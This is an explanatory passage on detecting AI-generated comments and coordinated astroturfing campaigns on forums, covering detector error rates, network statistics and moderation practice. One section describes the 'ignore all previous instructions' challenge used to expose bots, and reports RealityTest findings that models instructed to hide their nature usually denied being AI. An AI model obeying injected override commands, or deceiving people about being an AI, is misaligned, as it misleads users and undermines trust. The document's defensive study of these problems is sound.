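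Detection is even harder when a model imitates a particular person. On the imitations that Trokhymovych and colleagues generated, ready-made detectors had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.70, and no more than 0.63 on messages of up to 50 characters. The imitations were harder to detect when the model was larger or was given examples of the user's past conversations. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that giving GPT-4o extra training on social media posts reduced detectors' accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points.

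A detector can also fail by flagging too many people. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set several detectors to flag 1% of human texts and then tried them on passages of 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT's catch rate fell from 72% to 32%, while that of Binoculars held steady. A trained classifier called RADAR seemed to improve, but only because it also flagged 61% of the human passages. A forum that adopts a detector based on its results for long texts could get any of these outcomes.

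Commercial detectors have done much better on long texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should have contained almost no generated text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 generated texts, some of them Reddit posts. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still make no errors on 200 of them about one time in 20, so the smaller test can't rule out a false-positive rate high enough to matter on a busy forum.

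Detectors do worse in languages other than English. In one benchmark, Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English generated texts, and an open detector caught 36%. Detectors also flag text written by people. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one public detector flagged 9 of 33 sound Kazakh passages written by people, and another flagged 28. Shill and Nandi cite a 2023 study in which detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of English essays by non-native speakers.

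### How many flags are wrong

The share of flagged comments that really came from a model depends on the detector's accuracy and on how common generated comments are. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments, of which 5% are generated, and a detector catches 90% of the generated ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It correctly flags 450 comments and wrongly flags 190, so about 30% of its 640 flags are wrong. With the same detector, that percentage rises as generated comments become rarer.

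| Generated comments in 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 450 | 190 | 30% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| 20 (0.2%) | 18 | about 200 | 92% |

The share in the last row is close to the Zurich accounts' share of daily comments on r/changemyview. If those had been the only generated comments, real people would have written more than nine in ten of the flagged comments.

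Nobody knows which row describes a typical forum. Ibrahim and Zaki could not estimate the total share of generated text on Reddit, but they found that between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the generated share of posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. They found no such difference for comments.

Reducing false positives helps more than catching a few more bots. If the detector in the example wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human comments, the share of flags that are wrong in the middle row would fall from 69% to 10%. At Pangram 4's false positive rate on web pages, it would wrongly flag about one comment. A detector with so few false positives would largely solve this problem, but Pangram 4's result on web pages doesn't show that one exists for 40-word comments.

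Judging many comments from the same account is more promising. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 messages per account, the AUROC on real Twitter bots rose to about 0.97. They caution that these bots were easy to detect, because the dataset is old and contains only accounts that had given themselves away. Averaging also can't correct errors that aren't random. Someone who always writes formally may get a high score on every comment, so 20 scores would be no better evidence than one.

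Detectors may wrongly flag some groups more than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through an old detector, which flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may really have been generated. Still, Trokhymovych and colleagues oppose automatic bans based on their own detector and want a person to review any punishment.

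### How well people judge without a detector

Participants tested by Bouleimen and colleagues did only somewhat better than guessing, even though they saw a real Reddit conversation beside the generated one, a comparison forum readers don't have. They did best on conversations of eight comments and were close to guessing at 16, perhaps because their attention faded, though only the result for eight stood out statistically. Some complained that the generated comments were too long, although the models had been told to match the human word counts.

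People who often use language models seem to be much better at spotting generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who often used models for writing caught 92.7% of generated articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human ones. Four people who never used them for writing caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged 52.5%, which is close to guessing. These groups are tiny, and articles give a reader far more evidence than comments do. Even a moderator as accurate as the frequent users would be wrong in about 40% of accusations on a forum where 5% of comments are generated.

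Two raters in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) did well at spotting survey answers written by a model, most likely because the respondents had made no effort to disguise them. But an operator who has read advice about telltale phrases can tell the model to avoid them.

Casual language is a particularly bad guide to whether an account is human. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), 36 Finnish speakers questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 at the same time and tried to decide which was which. Of these, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. When they relied on features of the language, especially colloquial Finnish, they were wrong more often than right, because the model could write casually and some of the people wrote careful standard Finnish.

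A moderator who reviews comments for hours may also get tired. Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that 1,054 people could not reliably distinguish generated news from news written by people, and that accuracy declined after about 30 judgements. Participants averaged only about two judgements each, so the fatigue finding must rest on a small minority of them.

Asking a chatbot for a second opinion does not solve the problem. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), models were even more inclined than people to accept fake product reviews as real, and they did worse overall. Newer models may do better, but a chatbot's confident answer about one comment cannot replace a detector with known error rates.

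### Rhythm, history and changes of topic

Older bots often posted at high rates and regular intervals, and they posted around the clock. If an account posted 40 comments at random hours, the chance that none fell in a given seven-hour stretch of the day would be about one in a million, so an account without a quiet period soon looks odd. A quiet period doesn't prove that a person is posting, though, because an operator can have the software stop at night, just as the Zurich researchers had theirs wait before replying.

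An account's history can reveal a change of owner. Suppose an account discussed gardening until 2023, went silent, and came back to recommend the same headphones in every thread. Someone may have bought the account, or its original owner may have become interested in headphones. The recommendations are more suspicious than the silence. But in Vijeh's study of knife forums, the most insistent accounts had histories similar to those of other accounts.

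Contradictions in an account's life story are better evidence that a persona is false, but they don't show that software wrote the comments, since people invent lives online too. Uniformity, such as the similar lengths of the Zurich comments, suggests automation more directly.

There is little evidence on how well these signs work against accounts run by language models, especially on forums. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, cite an experiment in which detectors trained on older bots lost accuracy against a simulated network run by language models. Trokhymovych and colleagues write that platforms have made it harder for outsiders to get the account data that such detectors need. For now, unusual behaviour is a good reason to look more closely at an account, particularly if other accounts behave the same way.

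### Telling a suspected bot to ignore its instructions

Members can test a suspicious account by replying with a command, because a model may obey it. AI Weirdness' *Ignore all previous instructions* describes an early example, a Twitter bot that promoted remote work until users got it to threaten the president and write haiku about pigeons. WBUR's *ignore all bots* (2024) recounts how, in July 2024, Toby Muresianu told an account that had answered a joke about President Biden to ignore its instructions and write a poem about tangerines. The reply suggested that the account was a bot, and the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" became a meme.

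Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, defend telling a suspected bot to ignore its previous instructions as a peaceful way for users to expose propaganda accounts. They ran no experiment to measure how often the trick works. Their only example is a widely shared screenshot, which they describe as unverified, of an apparently pro-Russian account supplying a cupcake recipe. They argue that challenging a real person by mistake does little harm because the person will just be confused. That seems too optimistic for a forum where people already use "bot" as an insult. They also concede that readers may wrongly trust a bot that resists the challenge.

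Live conversations provide better evidence. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a model, then chose which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a persona, and 36% of the time when they did not. Questions about the weather or human experiences helped least. Participants were most accurate when they made a strange remark or told the other side to ignore its instructions, but few did either. In the Finnish experiment, questions aimed at the known weaknesses of models also seemed to help, though the result fell just short of statistical significance.

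Asking an account "Are you a bot?" works only if its operator has not prepared for the question. *RealityTest* (2026) collected 3,152 replies from people who were told to imagine a conversation and find out whether they were talking to an AI. About 31% asked directly, and 3% tried a trick such as the command to ignore instructions. The study then put direct questions to the models that had been the most honest in an earlier round. These models admitted to being AI in 75–91% of cases when they had no role to play, but in only 3–27% when given one added instruction never to say so.

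Silence after a challenge is weak evidence either way. The Zurich accounts almost never returned to a thread, software can filter out suspicious commands, and many people ignore rude strangers. A poem in reply is stronger evidence, but its strength depends on how many people would write one as a joke. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an account is a bot, and that one bot in five would obey the command. If one person in 100 would write a poem as a joke, a poem raises the probability that the account is a bot to 51%. If one person in 20 would, it raises the probability to only 17%. In both cases, silence lowers the probability from 5% to about 4%.

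People enjoy this kind of joke. NPR's *Millions of people are pretending to be AI chatbots* (2026) describes a comedian who set up fake AI websites and personally answered visitors' requests. Someone on a forum could also paste the challenge into a chatbot and post the poem it generates, even though the account belongs to a person.

### When a person and a model share an account

A hybrid account may not be clearly a bot or a human. The user in Kenya chose the message and had Claude write the posts, while a researcher approved every comment from the Zurich accounts. A sincere member may write a reply in Portuguese and have a model translate it, or ask a model to fix the grammar of a rough paragraph. The model then supplies some of the wording for the member's own opinion.

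Some detectors have a "mixed" label for such text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors rarely labelled an essay as AI, but false positives rose sharply when the researchers also counted "mixed" as a sign of AI use. A forum that wants to catch hybrid accounts therefore has to accept more false accusations against people who used no AI.

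AI detectors can flag a person's writing after a model has only lightly edited it. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), researchers had models lightly refine abstracts of academic papers. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and GPTZero flagged 38%, although neither had flagged any of the originals. But when the researchers ran generated abstracts through tools that disguise AI text, the detectors caught fewer than 4%. Comments are shorter and less formal than abstracts, so the rates may differ on a forum, but detectors could still flag a member who used a model only to fix grammar and miss an operator who disguised generated comments.

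Even a perfect detector would not separate astroturfing from honest participation.

| Who is behind the comment | Did a model write any of it? | Is it astroturfing? |
|---|---|---|
| A member who has a model translate a sincere opinion | Yes | No |
| A bot that says openly that it is one | Yes | No |
| An employee who secretly praises the company's headphones in their own words | No | Yes |
| An operator who edits a model's drafts for a hidden client | Yes | Yes |

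A forum may have reasons to restrict AI-assisted writing, but a moderator looking for a hidden sponsor needs to know whose opinion a comment expresses and who benefits from it. If a member says they used AI to translate their comment from Portuguese, asking for the original draft won't answer either question, since an operator can use a model to produce a Portuguese draft within seconds.

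## Finding accounts that work together

A campaign gains little from several accounts unless they act together. If the headphone maker wants it to look as if five people are praising its new headphones in one thread, five of its accounts have to post there. Each account may have a believable history, and an agitator may write for one of them while a language model writes for the rest. But real strangers rarely keep meeting in the same threads, so investigators look for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence.

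Researchers looking for accounts that work together don't have to decide first whether any of them is a bot. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, looked for coordinated groups on Twitter and then checked some of them with software that estimates how bot-like an account is. In two of the three cases they checked, most of the suspicious accounts looked human, so a bot detector alone would have missed them.

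### From shared threads to clusters

Investigators can adapt Pacheco and colleagues' method to almost any site. They first guess what the accounts have in common and choose a trace, a kind of behaviour that leaves a record. On a forum, the trace could be the threads an account comments in, the links it posts, its wording or its active hours. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a Twitter toolkit that can link accounts that reply to the same tweet, which is much like commenting in the same thread.

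Software then lists which accounts commented in which threads and gives more weight to the less popular threads, since meeting in a busy thread means little. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use the formula

weight = ln(1 + N/n)

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a thread with 500 commenters has a weight of 1.1, and a thread with five commenters has a weight of 5.3.

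Next, the software compares every pair of accounts. It represents each account as a list with one number per thread, which is the number of comments the account made there multiplied by the thread's weight. A common way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the lists' vector lengths. The result is 0 if the accounts share no threads and 1 if they divide their comments among threads in the same proportions. Each product includes the thread's weight twice, once for each account, so meeting in the five-person thread adds about 23 times as much to the sum as meeting in the 500-person one.

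Most pairs of accounts have only weak links, and the investigator discards these. Pacheco and colleagues usually kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of links. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) used five traces, including images and wording, and kept 1 link in 100,000. The accounts still linked form clusters, and a person reads their posts to see what they have been doing.

A strict similarity cutoff reduces false accusations, but flagging a fixed percentage of accounts always produces some suspects, even on a forum where nobody is coordinating. A better method is to estimate how often two unconnected accounts would be this similar by chance.

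### How many shared threads are too many

Suppose a forum has 10,000 threads, and two accounts have each commented in 50 of them. If both chose their threads at random, they would share 0.25 threads on average (50 × 50 / 10,000). Miccichè and Mantegna (2019), in *A primer on statistically validated networks*, give a formula for the probability of sharing exactly X:

P(X) = C(50, X) × C(9,950, 50 − X) / C(10,000, 50)

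Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up the results for eight or more shared threads gives a probability of about 1 in 10 billion.

A forum with 2,000 accounts has about 2 million pairs of accounts, so many pairs can look alike by coincidence. An investigator who checks every pair therefore needs the probability of a chance match to be very small before treating two accounts as coordinated.

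| Threads shared | Probability for one pair | Pairs expected by chance among 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1 in 510 | 3,900 |
| 5 or more | 1 in 220,000 | 9 |
| 7 or more | 1 in 230 million | 0.009 |
| 8 or more | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0002 |

About 3,900 pairs of accounts would share three threads by chance, so three shared threads are weak evidence that two accounts work together, though they might look damning to a moderator who has noticed only one pair. The strictest common correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of pairs. To keep the risk of any false alarm on the whole forum at 5%, a pair would have to share seven threads before being flagged. Miccichè and Mantegna warn that such a strict rule can miss many real connections.

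### When shared interests look like a campaign

The calculation has a serious flaw, because people don't choose threads at random. Suppose both accounts belong to headphone enthusiasts who comment only in the forum's 500 headphone threads. They would then share five threads on average, and about 11% of such pairs would share eight or more, an overlap that had odds of 1 in 10 billion when threads were chosen at random. Among 200 enthusiasts, about 2,200 pairs would overlap that much, even if none of them had ever exchanged a message.

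Investigators therefore have to compare suspects with people who share their interests. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) argues that the choice of chance model is part of the inference, not just a technical detail. Even comparing suspects with other headphone enthusiasts may be too crude, since some enthusiasts read only about wireless models or visit the forum only in the evening.

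Busy accounts also overlap more. Silva and colleagues allowed for this by simulating accounts that were as active as the real ones but picked hashtags, links or retweets at random, with popular ones coming up more often. The median similarity between two simulated accounts was about 0.2 when each had used hashtags ten times, and above 0.9 when each had used them 500 times. In data from a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier one.

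Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of their method on nine state-linked campaigns on Twitter. The best version averaged an AUROC of about 0.75. It separated a Venezuelan campaign's accounts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but scored only 0.34 on one of the Iranian campaigns, worse than guessing. Only about half of the campaigns' accounts had posted enough for the method to score them. An operator who abandons each account after one post, as Secondary Infektion's operators did, leaves the method almost nothing to compare.

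The method still doesn't account for topic, and Silva and colleagues caution that some of the overlap it finds may reflect shared interests. The same problem arises on other sites. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) reports that its method for TikTok probably picked up many people who weren't coordinating, partly because TikTok makes it easy to find videos by hashtag or sound.

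### The campaigns that copied

Before language models, a much simpler test worked well. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) studied 33 campaigns, nearly all of which Twitter had exposed by February 2021. It linked two accounts if they posted the same text within a minute of each other, or if they retweeted the same post within a minute of each other at least ten times. On average, this connected 74% of a campaign's accounts to at least one other.

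The researchers compared accounts from several campaigns with those of ordinary users from the same countries who tweeted at a similar rate, including some who used the same hashtags. In the Russian campaign aimed at Americans, the test caught more than 80% of the accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary users. Campaign accounts also posted mostly during office hours and less on days off, while ordinary users were busier in the evening.

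Schoch and colleagues attribute these patterns to the way campaigns employ people. The organisers want many convincing, independent voices, but hired posters have little reason to put in effort that their supervisors can't check. So they copy text and post it from several accounts at once, much as the Chinese water army's posters did.

Twitter might have found the campaigns by looking for the same patterns, in which case the 74% figure would be too high. Schoch and colleagues partly addressed this by including a South Korean secret service campaign, whose account names came from agents' laptops rather than from Twitter. But nearly all of this evidence concerns people who had to write or copy each message. People who can have a language model reword a message in a second no longer need to copy to save effort.

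### What rewording hides

Accounts in the first known networks to post generated text were still easy to link. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Detectors of generated text could not tell them from human accounts, but the accounts replied to and retweeted one another in a dense cluster and promoted suspicious websites. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) notes that these accounts may look normal individually, even though they post and interact in very similar ways. But their operator was careless, and some of the tweets revealed that a model had written them.

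In October 2026, Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested more careful campaigns with TeleTwin, a testbed built from 1.07 million messages on 195 public Telegram channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They had an open-weight model write campaigns for 5 to 20 invented channels and added the posts to a copy of the real data, without posting anything on Telegram. Because they had added the channels themselves, they knew which ones a detector should find. Each invented channel had ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that pushed a fictional story, such as a relief group diverting aid convoys.

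| What the detector compares | Easy case | AUROC | Harder case | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every channel copies the same post | 1.00 | Every channel has its own paraphrase | 0.36–0.53 |
| Timing | Channels post within five minutes of each other | 0.95–0.97 | Channels spread posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | Paraphrases repeat distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Claims are vague and name nobody | 0.74–0.80 |
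| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

A detector of shared links also worked perfectly on posts that contained a link, but was useless without one. So an operator could defeat three traditional detectors by rewording the posts, spreading them out and leaving out the link. Comparing the meaning of posts was much more robust. It found campaigns whose channels wrote in two languages as easily as those that used one, because the software gives similar scores to a sentence and its translation.

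The quiet campaigns were hard to find despite AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.94. An analyst who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, a cutoff low enough to catch 80% of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6% of the real ones, or roughly 32 real channels for eight from the campaign. The detector wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran but none of the Israeli ones, though there were only eight of those. Channels that relayed the same news sources were especially likely to look coordinated.

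These figures may not apply to forums, because Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers, whereas forum members answer one another. Coordinated accounts are probably harder to find on a forum by comparing the meaning of posts, because everyone who replies to a question about a broken headphone is likely to write about broken headphones. But operators may find it harder to disguise their timing. A Telegram channel loses little by spreading posts over six hours, but most readers of a forum thread may have left by then, and early votes count most under ranking formulas such as Reddit's old one.

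### What remains to compare

An operator can vary the wording of every comment, but the accounts still have to reach the right readers. Suppose an operator has 40 accounts and wants five of them to comment in each of 100 threads about headphones. If the operator rotates the accounts evenly, any two will appear together in only about 1.3 of those threads, too few to make the pair look suspicious. But the 40 accounts form 780 pairs, and those pairs produce 1,000 joint appearances in total. If each account comments in 50 of the forum's 10,000 threads, chance would produce only about 195.

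Although the operator has hidden every pair, someone who examines those 40 accounts together could still detect the group. This is one reason to combine weak evidence. In Silva and colleagues' tests, scoring an account by its links to all its partners worked slightly better than using only its strongest link. The calculation for the 40 accounts has the same weakness as before, though, since 40 sincere headphone enthusiasts would also post in the same threads more often than chance predicts. It would be stronger evidence if the accounts gathered in threads about one brand and largely ignored other headphone threads.

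Campaign accounts may also support one another's comments. The simulated agents in Orlando and colleagues' study did this, especially when they knew who their teammates were. Shared infrastructure can also reveal a group, since an operator may register accounts in batches, use the same network connection for several of them or buy them from one seller. Hiding each of these connections takes money or time, whereas rewording a comment takes very little of either.

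### Bots in simulated subreddits

Reply patterns can help detect bots even when the text does not. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) built a dataset from six news subreddits, with 1,907 real Reddit accounts and 1,000 accounts run by GPT-4o-mini. The bots had to spread false stories about wars and American politics while also joining in harmless discussions. They imitated real users' posting frequency and ratio of posts to comments. The researchers compared 11 detectors on this dataset and five older datasets, and four of the detectors show the pattern.

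| What the detector uses | Accuracy on Twitter accounts, 2015 dataset | Accuracy on Twitter accounts, 2020 dataset | Accuracy on BotSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account statistics (random forest) | 97% | 85% | 76% |
| Text | 96% | 71% | 51% |
| Text and account statistics | 95% | 85% | 68% |
| Who replies to whom, with text and account statistics (BotRGCN) | 99% | 87% | 90% |

Since two-thirds of the BotSim accounts belonged to people, labeling every account human would have been right about 66% of the time. The detector that relied on text did worse, and adding account statistics barely helped. The researchers had trained each detector on part of the dataset they tested it on, so these failures weren't simply because the kind of bot was unfamiliar.

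BotRGCN's 90% is less impressive than it looks because the human comments came from Reddit's archives, so bots could answer people but no person could answer a bot. The absence of those replies helped the detector tell bots from people. When the researchers reversed some of the links to imitate people answering bots, accuracy fell at first. On a real forum, a successful bot would receive plenty of human replies. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports better results than 11 earlier detectors, but it used the same data, which has no human replies to bots.

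A simulation can make detection artificially hard as well as artificially easy. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a model wrote for most of the ordinary channels too. The detector that compared meaning had identified one of these campaigns perfectly in the real data, but its AUROC fell to about 0.6 in the simulation. The campaign channels also published more cover posts in this test, but the detector did worse mainly because the ordinary channels resembled one another too closely. It rated them about 40 times as coordinated as real channels. This is mainly a reason to distrust tests run entirely inside simulations, but sincere members of a real forum might also come to look coordinated if many of them let a few popular chatbots write their comments.

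### What outsiders, platforms and AI companies can see

How well any of these methods work depends on who is using them.

| Who is investigating | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators and outside researchers | Public comments, threads and posting times | Who voted, network addresses, prompts |
| The company that runs the forum | All of that, plus votes, reports, sign-up details and network addresses | Prompts, private chats elsewhere, who is paying |
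| An AI company | Its customers' prompts, drafts and work reports | Which accounts posted the text, and anything written with a downloaded model |

Outsiders have the least data to work with. On Reddit they can see that ten accounts comment in the same threads, but not that those accounts vote for one another, which may be most of what they do. *Cross-Subreddit Behavior as Open-Source Indicators of Coordinated Influence* (2025) looked for signs of a campaign among people active in both r/Sino and r/China, two subreddits with opposing views of China. It identified users whose language, emotional tone and behaviour differed from those of Reddit users in general. But people who argue in both subreddits are unusual to begin with, so these differences justify a closer look but are not evidence of a campaign.

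Researchers also depend on platforms to tell them which accounts belonged to past campaigns. Silva and colleagues say such data are extremely hard to get because most platforms lack transparency. The available data come mostly from campaigns that were detected. A method that finds three-quarters of the accounts in those campaigns may find far fewer in one that has escaped notice.

Platforms can test a suspicion against technical records. If eight accounts with overlapping activity also log in from the same network address, a shared interest in headphones doesn't explain the shared address. The address isn't conclusive, since a family or university may share one, and a careful operator can give every account its own. Schoch and colleagues note that Twitter used network addresses along with tips from industry partners and law enforcement.

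An AI company may not need statistics to tell that posts are coordinated. When the user in Kenya asked Claude for a batch of 50 posts, the request showed that one person was behind all of them. The company can't see where the posts went, but it could share examples of the text to help a platform find the accounts, and the platform could then look for others that behave the same way. No AI company sees the requests of an operator who runs a model at home, but the forum can still see the operator's accounts log in, vote and comment.

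### Activists and fans

Evidence that accounts work together doesn't show that anyone is lying. Di Marco and colleagues distinguish coordinated behaviour, which outsiders can measure, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which the accounts also mislead people about who they are. They use only the first term for the accounts they studied from the 2019 British election, because their data couldn't show whether the accounts were authentic.

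Genuine supporters can look highly coordinated. When Pacheco and colleagues compared the sequences of hashtags that accounts tweeted, the largest cluster they found on one day in October 2018 contained 404 accounts. These accounts had tweeted through Backfire Trump, an app that sent President Trump a message whenever someone died from gun violence. If the account holders chose to use the app, they were automating their campaigning but not pretending to be anyone else.

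Not all activism produces such close matches. Schoch and colleagues studied a German campaign that used a common hashtag to encourage vaccination against COVID-19. Participants wrote their own messages, posted at ordinary times, and copied one another about as rarely as randomly chosen users did. The researchers argue that members of grassroots movements take cues from one another, so their posts spread gradually and vary along the way, whereas hired posters respond to central instructions. But Schroeder and colleagues warn that real movements can also surge suddenly, and that operators could train AI agents to imitate their statistical patterns.

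People persuaded by a campaign are even harder to tell apart from the accounts running it. In the simulated Telegram, some ordinary channels that saw a campaign's posts restated its story in their own words. In runs where the campaign paraphrased its posts, 11 of the roughly 65 ordinary channels that the detector wrongly flagged had done this. If the headphone maker's accounts convince real members to repeat a rumour about a rival, a detector that compares meaning may put both groups in the same cluster. Timing can help separate them, since the campaign's accounts should have started the rumour and the persuaded members repeated it later.

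Fans raise a similar difficulty, as Vijeh found with the knife collectors who kept recommending one brand. A group of headphone owners might meet in a chat room, agree to answer beginners' questions and turn up in every thread about their favourite model. Unlike a campaign, they may be happy to say that they coordinate, and their chat room may have had a public invitation for years. If a company secretly funded the group, the members' comments, votes and network addresses would look the same, and the evidence of astroturfing would be in the company's financial records.

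## How moderators defend a forum

Volunteer moderators work through a list of posts waiting for a decision, which Reddit calls the mod queue, with perhaps a minute for each. They can't open a company's financial records and seldom have time for network analysis, so they can rarely find out who is behind an account. They mostly decide whether a post stays up and whether its author may post again.

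For *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026), Taposhi, Anwar and colleagues interviewed 17 admins and moderators of a private Facebook group for Bangladeshis who want to study abroad. The group has about 226,900 members and 30 volunteers. One moderator said that checking a membership request takes at least 60 to 90 seconds and that the queue sometimes passes a thousand. At that rate, a thousand requests take 17 to 25 hours. The moderator wished for a button that would reject 300 bots at once. Another said that anyone who looks at a thousand profiles a day can spot the fake ones immediately. Nobody tested that claim, though a Facebook profile under a real name gives moderators more to check than a pseudonymous comment.

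### What a moderator sees

Moderators usually notice an account because a filter has held one of its posts, a member has reported it, or it reminds a moderator of an account banned last week. They then read its past posts. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) draws on interviews about AI-generated content with 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023. The moderators, who together ran more than 100 subreddits, looked for signs of it in an account's writing and behaviour. This took a lot of time, and they knew the signs were unreliable. One complained of answers that missed the question and hedged more than a person would.

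Better models have probably made some of those signs useless. The interviews covered only communities that restricted AI text, so they don't show what Reddit's moderators think in general. But eight of the 15 moderators said they had seen malicious uses, and five, who ran some of the largest subreddits, described broad attacks on their communities.

Checking an account's history has become harder since Reddit began letting members hide some or all of their posts from their profiles. A subreddit's moderators can still see a member's full history for 28 days after the member posts, comments or writes to them, according to Social Media Today. PPC Land's *Reddit profile privacy feature enables bot farms to conceal spam operations* reports moderators' complaints that 28 days is too short to follow a well-organised spam campaign. The setting affects ordinary members more, because they can no longer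 compare what a persona claims in different communities if its posts are hidden. It also protects people who don't want members of an audio forum to read their questions about an illness.

### Applications and invitations

Someone who runs their own server can see more than a Reddit moderator can, including users' network addresses. In *The future of forums is lies, I guess*, Kyle Kingsbury, writing as Aphyr, describes how much this helps. Kingsbury helps run a server for about 600 queer leather enthusiasts on Mastodon, a network of independently run social media sites. Applicants have to write a sentence or two about their connection to the leather and kink scene. The question kept out people who had come across the server by mistake, and in almost six years the server had only a handful of spam accounts.

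An applicant called "mrfr" described a long-standing interest in the community, mentioned consent and named a few favourite practices. Kingsbury thought the application sounded slightly like a language model had written it, but approved it because some applications from real people sounded that way too. A few hours later, the account posted an advertisement for a market research report on graphene batteries.

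Accounts with the same name had applied to join other Mastodon servers, with a text that suited each one. On a server called ni.hil.ist, the applicant claimed to like irony and existential reflection, and the moderators rejected the application. Kingsbury strongly suspects that the company Market Research Future, or a contractor, had a language model study each server and write a matching application. The evidence is circumstantial, based on the style of the texts and on how unlikely a person would be to put so much effort into advertising to 600 people.

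The administrators recognized the accounts as a group because they all used the same name, linked to the same website and connected from Indian IP addresses. An operator could easily avoid these mistakes. Kingsbury saw no way to screen out more convincing bot applications without also rejecting real people, for whom a niche community may be hard to replace. A real member obsessed with batteries would look much like a bot that alternates between posting about kink and battery chemistry.

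A human agitator has even less trouble with an application question. An employee of the headphone maker who loves audio equipment can answer truthfully about everything except the employer. The question therefore works mainly against operators who want many accounts, and a fee has a similar effect. In a comment on Kingsbury's post, Tim Bray says the server CoSocial charges $50 a year. If four in five comments stay up, the fee adds $1.25 to the cost of each surviving comment from an account that makes 50, and $62.50 if moderators ban the account after its first comment. A spammer could not afford to keep replacing banned accounts at that price, but a company that needs only two credible accounts could easily pay for them. The fee would also keep out some honest people who can't afford it, and Bray thinks it is probably much higher than it needs to be.

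Kingsbury also considered admitting only people who had met a moderator in person. This would shut out people who are closeted, isolated or living under a repressive government, and they may need the community most. Another reader suggested a chain of referrals, as in private file-sharing communities. Referrals make a member answerable for each newcomer, so moderators who expose a sockpuppet can trace it to whoever vouched for it. But an agitator with real friends on the forum can get in through a referral, and members tend to trust someone a friend has vouched for.

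### Minimum age and karma

Age and karma thresholds stop an operator from opening an account, planting a story and leaving within the hour, as Secondary Infektion's operators did. The thresholds do little against an operator who buys accounts, since one from 2022 costs 56 cents. A moderator of r/news told Lloyd and colleagues about an influence operation whose accounts had built up karma through automated comments, and thought that generated text made this harder to spot.

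Account age and karma thresholds hurt honest newcomers most. A campaign can buy an old account today, while someone who joined yesterday to ask about broken headphones has to wait or earn karma elsewhere. Stuff (2026) reports that in August 2026 Reddit described these thresholds as "invisible barriers" for new users and said it would rely on them less. The design firm ZURB pointed out in its newsletter that the barriers that keep newcomers out also stop spam.

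Reddit offers a Reputation Filter, which combines karma with other signals, such as whether the account is verified. According to Reddit, moderators reverse its removals less often than those based on account age and karma limits. That suggests the filter makes fewer mistakes, but moderators can reverse only the removals they look at, and a newcomer whose first post disappears may simply leave. Neither method is likely to catch an agitator who posts from an ordinary, long-used personal account.

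### Filters and shared bot lists

Reddit's AutoModerator program removes or holds posts according to rules that moderators write, such as a list of forbidden words. The 16 moderators of popular subreddits interviewed for one study still had to clean up after the program (MIT Technology Review, 2019). The Facebook group uses similar tools, but its volunteers still read what the filters let through and make decisions that a word filter could not. They once hesitated over a member's notes and videos for an English exam, which looked like advertising. After discussing the post privately, they approved it because it might help others.

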